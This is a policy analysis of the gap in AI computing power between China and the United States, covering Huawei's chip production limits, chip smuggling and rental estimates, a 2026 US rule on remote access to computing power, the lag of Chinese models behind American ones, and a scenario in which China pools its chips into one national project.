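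Epoch AI expects the gap in speed per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, which matches the gap between Huawei's Ascend 960 and the original four-chiplet version of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra. Nvidia has reportedly replaced that version with a two-chiplet one, so the gap may be closer to nine times.

The difference in output is much larger and growing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the figure at around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in $12 billion in about ten days.

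The first of two limits on production is the manufacture of the processors themselves. The most advanced factories print very fine circuits using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML cannot sell them to China, so the Chinese manufacturer SMIC uses older equipment and has to discard more faulty chips. Huawei got around this for a time by ordering about 3 million pieces of silicon from TSMC through a proxy company. Heim estimates that they provided as much computing power as a million H100s. The US government has since tightened the rules for chip manufacturers.

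The second limit is HBM, which Epoch AI considers the main bottleneck. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough to replace it. Huawei has acknowledged that it cannot meet domestic demand for its chips. The Russian article *Покупать физический сервер необязательно* reports that Huawei raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components. In 2026, buyers were therefore paying much more than a year earlier for both the permitted Nvidia chips and the Chinese alternative.

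Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, face the same restrictions on manufacturing equipment. Better domestic designs will do little to close the gap until Chinese factories can make many more processors and much more memory.

### More chips in place of better ones

Heim estimates that matching 100,000 B200s would take about 300,000 of Huawei's older Ascend 910Cs. China can build power plants quickly, so the extra electricity they need is less of a problem there than in the United States.

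Huawei also builds very large scale-up systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips, more than five times as many as an NVL72 rack. The discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* includes the argument that such systems could rival Nvidia's for both training and inference if cost didn't matter and everything worked. Linking so many chips could matter for very large models, which are slow to serve on small groups of chips. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C. If each has 384 chips, together they are equivalent to about 130,000 B200s by Heim's ratio.

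But using more chips also takes more processor silicon and memory, which China is short of. AI Futures Project, citing SemiAnalysis, notes that CloudMatrix needs about twice as much of each as an Nvidia system with the same performance. The disadvantage is larger against Rubin. Matching the 8-bit speed of 200,000 Rubins would take 3.5 million Ascend 950DTs. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, which by that measure would equal about 9,100 Rubins, or about 127 Rubin racks.

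Huawei's large systems have arrived more slowly than its announcements suggest. In 2025, it announced an Ascend 950 system with up to 8,192 chips, but the one it showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Software is another disadvantage of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as buggy, poorly documented and unstable. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. In September 2026, leading Chinese developers were still training mainly on Nvidia chips and using Chinese ones for inference.

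Chinese companies are even trying to buy workstation cards in bulk. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards, mostly for inference, at about $11,400 each. The cards comply with the export rules, but one person involved said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5% to 10% of their orders, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

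### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling has probably given China more computing power than the H20 did. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The H20s sold by April 2025 amounted to about 224,000 H100-equivalents.

Trade records support part of the smuggling estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy servers with roughly 90,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents, so most of the median estimate must depend on other routes and other evidence.

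The median would be about a third of China's total, which implies that the country had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 10% of the world's stock, compared with 72% for the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5%, but it leaves out smuggled chips. Dean uses the same data but counts electrical power instead of computing speed, and gets a share of about 11%. If the 5% and 11% figures refer to the same chips, Chinese companies' chips do less than half as much computing per watt as the rest of the world's, as one would expect of an older and weaker stock.

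Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). There is no good public estimate of how much Chinese companies rented.

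That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new rule began requiring suppliers to get a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres that already exceed that amount have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

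The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (teraFLOP/s times bits per number). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. It equals about 200 GB300s or 86 Rubins, so a Chinese company could rent one Rubin rack without a licence, but not two. The limit is fixed, so it will cover fewer chips with each generation, and even small projects on the newest hardware will need a licence.

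The rule's effect will depend on enforcement, since a data centre may not know who ultimately owns its customers. If the rule works, Chinese developers will lose their main legal route to Blackwell and Rubin chips.

### The lag between Chinese and American models

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese hardware is. Epoch AI compares models by its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

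| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Best Chinese model and Gemini 3 Pro, end of 2025 | 9 points |
| Open and closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points, on average |
| Computing power, United States and China | About 7 to 1 |

The third row compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI does not limit the comparison to Chinese models, but the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese.

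Open models probably came no closer to closed models in ability, even though the time they took to catch up to each level fell from seven months to four. The frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a gap of eight points equals about seven months. The same gap equals four months only if closed models improved faster in 2026, at around 24 points a year.

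Other comparisons show a smaller gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. In July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 ranked third on one independent index, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot's own results put it ahead of Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests. The independent ranking is better evidence because companies choose which of their own test results to publish.

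The hardware gap alone would suggest a longer lag. The computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a developer with a seventh of the computing power should be about 15 months behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years.

The main reason for the difference is that training one good model takes only a small part of a country's chips. A company that received 10,000 H200s in 2026 could do about 6 × 10²⁵ operations by running them for three months at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. That is three times the training computation of GPT-4, roughly Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, and about 15 times what Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models of 2025.

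Methods also spread quickly between the two countries, and Chinese developers can use distillation to learn from the leaders' models. It is less clear whether they use computing power more efficiently than American developers do. DeepSeek-R1 matched the score of xAI's Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the training computation, but R1 had extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which the tested version of Grok 3 apparently lacked. Astral Codex Ten attributes most claims of superior Chinese efficiency to mistakes in counting chips. Early reports put DeepSeek's budget at $6 million, but AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that estimated the real cost at about $1.6 billion.

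Worse hardware also takes time to lead to worse models. The H800 was only slightly weaker than the H100, and Chinese companies bought many H800s before October 2023. Kimi K3's ranking shows that Chinese models had not fallen much further behind by July 2026. But the first models trained on Blackwell are only about a year old, so the lag could grow in 2027, especially if the new rule cuts off rented chips.

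The shortage of chips shows more clearly in how much companies can sell. Heim compares computing power to factory production lines. A company with few of them can still make an excellent product, but not in large quantities. According to Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That gap is close in size to the gap in computing power, though lower prices and a smaller domestic market for paid software may explain part of it.

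### One national project

China could narrow the gap with the leading American developer by putting most of its chips into a single project, because American computing power is divided among many companies and much of it does not go to frontier AI. AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which China holds 15% of the world's computing power and gives two-thirds of it to one national effort. That project would have 10% of the world's total, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American developer, and would stay three to six months behind.

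By Epoch AI's more recent estimates, two-thirds of China's stock at the end of 2025 was about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than Anthropic had at the time, and about three-quarters of what OpenAI had. So even with a seventh of the United States' computing power, China could have had a project almost as well equipped as the best American ones.

The advantage of pooling chips shrinks if the leaders' shares keep growing. If OpenAI and Anthropic meet their forecasts, they will have an average of 12% to 15% of the world's computing power each by the end of 2026. If China's share stayed at 10%, a project that pooled two-thirds of China's computing power would have less than 7% of the world's. China can pool its existing chips only once, so the project would then need new ones to keep up.

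A country would also find it hard to pool all its chips for one large training run. China's stock includes H800s, H20s, smuggled Hopper and Blackwell chips, and several kinds of Ascend, spread over many sites. Such a mixture is better suited to experiments and inference. Companies that gave up their chips to the pool would have to cut back the services they run on them.

There was little sign of such a project in late 2026, when the largest Chinese companies were still placing their own orders. The government has taken a smaller step in that direction. CNA cites a report that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips for inference where possible. A single cluster of 200,000 H200s would have the peak 8-bit speed of about 80,000 GB200s, enough for a training run nearly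 as large as OpenAI's biggest in 2026. If ten or twenty companies divided the chips, each could do only much smaller runs.
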